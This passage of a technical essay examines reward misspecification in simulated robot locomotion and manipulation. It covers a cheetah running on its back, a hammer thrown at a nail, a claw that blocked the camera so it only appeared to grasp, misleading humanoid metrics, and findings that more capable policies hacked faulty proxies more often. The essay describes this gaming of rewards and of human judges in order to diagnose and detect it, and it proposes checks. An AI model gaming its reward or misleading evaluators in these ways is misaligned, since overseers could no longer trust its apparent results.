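where v is forward speed. The episode lasts 1,000 steps whatever position the cheetah is in. The formula has no terms for feet, height or posture, so sliding along on its back earns the cheetah as much as running at the same speed with the same effort.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) shows a simulated cheetah that learned to move forwards on its back. Irpan guesses that the policy first found, through random movements, that falling forwards scored better than standing still, and then that one strong push turned the fall into a backflip, which scored slightly more. He thinks that once the cheetah landed on its back every time, moving forwards from there was easier to learn than getting up and running.

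Irpan calls this a local optimum because he reserves "reward hacking" for behaviour that earns more reward than the intended solution. A designer who has an example of the intended gait can tell which problem occurred by scoring both gaits with the same reward function. If the intended gait scores higher, training got stuck, and more exploration or different starting positions may help. If the odd gait scores higher, the reward function needs changing, since a better optimiser would only find the odd gait more reliably.

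Gaits that look very different can also score the same. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) trained three simulated bodies on obstacle courses, mainly rewarding forward speed, in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*. The two simpler bodies behaved much the same in every run, but the humanoid's gaits varied widely between training seeds, and some were "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory". Some of the differences came with slower learning or lower scores, which suggests local optima, but others didn't affect performance. The team still got several good-looking gaits for each terrain, but they could distinguish gaits with equal scores only by looking at them.

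In Swimmer, a task in which a jointed body moves through a simulated fluid, Henderson and colleagues found that a policy can get a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. That is higher than the average return of three of the four algorithms they tested (107 for PPO, and 50 and 31 for two others). The flailing policy's learning curve can also look like a successful one. They recommend showing the trained policy in action as well as reporting its return.

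Some researchers still use the return as evidence of good movement. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) takes an average return of 9,668 on HalfCheetah as confirmation of stable and effective locomotion. Over 1,000 steps, this corresponds to roughly 10 metres per second, which is strong evidence of speed but not of posture. To get cheetahs that moved in particular styles, *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment* (2026) trained them with additional reward functions for those styles.

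### A thrown hammer and a misplaced claw

Manipulation rewards can also leave out part of the task. Irpan retells a story about a simulated hand that had to hammer in a nail. The reward measured how far the nail went in, and the robot punched the nail in with its limbs. The researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the robot then picked it up and threw it at the nail. The new term corrected the fault the researcher had seen, but the reward still didn't require the robot to hold the hammer while striking.

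In another of Irpan's stories, a robot arm had to reach a point above a table. The software defined the point relative to the table, which wasn't fixed to the floor. The arm slammed the table until it fell over, and the target happened to land next to the end of the arm. He heard both stories second-hand and hadn't seen videos of either.

Rewards learned from human feedback can have this weakness too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of short movement segments and used their choices to train the policy. About an hour of human time was enough to train complex new behaviours. In one case from this work, a simulated claw was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding it.

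The claw's reward came from human judgements rather than a sum of terms, so there was no weight to correct. The problem was that the judges couldn't see the gap between the claw and the object. A second camera angle or a contact measurement would have revealed the gap.

### Misleading measurements on one humanoid

Bora documents four cases in which a simulated 69-kilogram humanoid scored well but moved badly. In the first, the waist stayed at its 45-degree limit, even though the policy had a higher total reward and fell less often than the corrected one. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the corrected reward has an extra term. Bora had removed the waist penalty because it was missing from the settings of another robot, which turns with its hips instead of its waist.

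Even a small penalty can keep a joint away from its limit. Suppose that turning the waist by angle q adds gq to the return through its side effects, while a penalty subtracts μq². The best angle is then

q = g/(2μ)

With g = 0.1 and μ = 1, the waist turns 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. Without the penalty, it turns until it reaches the stop.

The second case involves a curriculum, which makes the task harder as the policy improves. The robot had to lift one leg by following a reference motion. A gate increased the size of the lift whenever the average joint error was below 0.25 radians. The lifting hip missed its target by 1.03 radians (59 degrees), but the logged average error was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians.

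The average covered ten joints and the whole motion, while the hip's miss lasted for about 30 per cent of it. The miss therefore added only 1.03 × 0.3/10 = 0.03 radians to the average. To fail the gate by itself, the hip would have had to miss by more than 8 radians, over a full turn. The robot kept both feet on the floor, so a test for falls didn't detect the problem either. The gate raised the difficulty seven times, each time about as soon as its rules allowed. Bora argues that a gate that never blocks an increase provides no information about the policy's skill.

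In the third case, a measure of foot height reached 61 to 69 per cent of its target during training, but the policy produced no lift when Bora ran it without exploration noise. The noise had been moving the ankle targets by about 40 degrees, which tipped the foot onto its toe and raised the foot's centre of mass. The foot was still carrying about 360 newtons, roughly half the robot's weight. Averaging over more training episodes wouldn't have corrected this, because the noise had the same effect in all of them.

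In the last case, a push test, Bora reset all the simulated robots together, waited a fixed time and pushed them all at once, so every robot was at the same point in its stride. A push that changed the robot's speed by 0.5 metres per second made 88 per cent of the robots fall, while a push of 2.0 metres per second from the same side made only 50 per cent fall. Testing more robots would have made these percentages more precise, but would not have corrected the error caused by pushing at only one point in the stride.

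Bora then gave each robot its own random push time within a one-second window. The table shows the results over four directions.

| Push | Falls while walking | Falls while standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 3% | 10% |
| 1.0 m/s | 27% | 38% |
| 1.5 m/s | 35% | 44% |
| 2.0 m/s | 47% | 62% |

Stronger pushes now caused more falls, as expected. The window can still favour some parts of the stride. For example, if a stride takes 0.8 seconds, a one-second window samples a quarter of it twice as often as the rest. A window that lasts a whole number of strides avoids this.

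The arithmetic behind the average and the push timing also applies to other robots, but results from one simulated robot can't show how often such errors mislead designers in practice.

### Do more capable policies exploit rewards more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether stronger learners exploit a faulty reward more. They wrote nine faulty rewards, called proxies, for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, managing blood glucose and playing an Atari game. They trained policies on each proxy, then scored them on the true objective. They varied capability by changing network size and, in some tasks, training time, action precision or observation quality.

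For five of the nine proxies, the true score fell as capability increased, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly. One traffic policy controlled cars joining a motorway. The true objective included short journeys, but the proxy measured average speed. Small networks let the cars merge, while large networks stopped them before they joined. This kept the average speed high because most cars were already on the main road, but it left the stopped cars stuck.

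The type of fault seemed to matter. A wrong weight lowered the true score in one of four cases, while measuring the wrong quantity lowered it in three of four. The ninth proxy, which measured only part of the road, also lowered it. If robot rewards behave the same way, a missing or badly chosen term is more dangerous than an imperfect weight, but nine examples are too few to establish this.

Longer training can also make a wrong weight harmful. In the Atari game, one proxy penalised rough movement too little. The true score first rose with the proxy score, then fell as training continued. Pan and colleagues found that reward hacking occurred even though most proxies correlated strongly with the true reward.

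None of the four tasks involves a robot. The closest robot evidence here is an experiment by Abdolhosseini, described by Reda and colleagues, that multiplied the torque limits of simulated walkers by 0.6 to 1.6. Stronger motors led to higher returns, but Reda and colleagues warn that high torque limits tend to produce unnatural movement. With weak motors, training got stuck more often, and below a certain limit the walkers didn't learn to walk at all. The experiment is only an analogy because it changed the strength of the body, not the capability of the learner. Reda and colleagues suggest starting with high limits so the policy can find a gait, then lowering them.

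Greater capability can sometimes improve behavior even when the reward is flawed. Better exploration might have led the cheetah to run on its feet instead of its back, since that would presumably have earned more reward. In one version of the Atari game, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and also scored more points in the real game.

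### What counts as unnatural

A gait may seem unnatural because it doesn't look like an animal's or like the gaits people expect from robots. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) points out that most learned policies trot because trotting keeps the body's velocity nearly constant, which is what velocity tracking rewards. Animals don't usually walk at constant body velocity, since it takes extra effort. Without velocity tracking, the paper's quadruped took larger, smoother steps in an asymmetric three-phase gait that gave it an "organic appearance".

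But the more natural-looking policy learned to walk in only one direction, which differed between training runs, and it turned around instead of walking backwards or sideways. According to the paper, this can be a problem when the robot has to walk back and forth repeatedly.

A robot's joints, motors and mass distribution differ from an animal's, so a movement that looks odd may suit the robot's body. One example is the Shadow Hand's tendency to grip with its little finger.

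In other cases, an odd gait shows that the reward is missing a term. Escontrela and colleagues trained an A1 robot with only a velocity reward, and it learned to vibrate its legs, using several times as much energy as the policy that learned from a dog's movements. That energy use is a reason to reject the gait regardless of how it looks.

Bora's twisted waist is harder to judge because the policy fell less often than the corrected one. A designer who cared only about falls might keep it. But a waist at its limit can't turn any further in that direction, and on a real robot, constant pressure against the stop could damage the joint. If either problem matters, the reward needs a term for it.

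A designer can compare an odd gait with a conventional one on energy, peak torque, impact force and falls after a push. If the odd gait does clearly worse on something that matters, the reward probably needs a new or stronger term. If it does equally well, changing it is a matter of taste, unless appearance is part of the task, as it is for a robot based on an animated character.

### Checks for a trained policy

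The cases above suggest several checks.

| Check | Fault it could expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log every reward term | one term outweighing the task | faults that have no term |
| Log every joint's angle and torque | waist at its limit | bad contacts |
| Turn off exploration noise | false foot height | sensitivity to sensor noise |
| Measure the peak error of each joint | hip missing by 59° | errors in the reference motion |
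| Measure contacts | loaded foot, claw that isn't touching the object | ugly or wasteful movement |
| Randomise push times | misleading push test | disturbances other than pushes |
| Watch video from several angles | cheetah on its back, curled-up swimmer | forces and heat |
| Run the policy on hardware | simulator errors | rare failures |

Logging the joint angles would have revealed the twisted waist immediately, because the waist's angle never changed. The reward had no waist term, so a log of the reward terms would not have shown the problem.

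For the leg lift, Bora proposes replacing the average error with the largest error among the joints the motion uses. A contact test also requires the lifted foot to carry less than 1 newton for a minimum share of the swing. A foot that tips onto its toe while still supporting half the robot's weight fails this test.

A strict test also has to be achievable. Bora at one point required the foot to be in the air for 50 per cent of the swing, but the reference motion at half size kept it in the air for only about 30 per cent. Running the reference motion before training, without corrections from the policy, reveals such a mistake.

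Test conditions should also stay the same between training stages. When Bora resumed training from a saved policy, the software didn't restore the curriculum's level. The top commanded speed dropped from 1.7 to 1.0 metres per second, and the terrain became easier. The scores logged before and after the restart therefore came from different tasks.

One of Bora's tests combined push directions by reporting the largest push that caused no falls in at least one of them. The result therefore left out the 38 per cent of robots that fell when pushed from another direction. To claim that a robot withstands a push from any side, a designer has to report the result for the worst direction.

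Hardware trials are the most direct test, but they are slow, so most papers report only a few. If a robot completes ten independent trials without falling, its true fall rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. After 100 trials without a fall, the upper limit is about 3 per cent.
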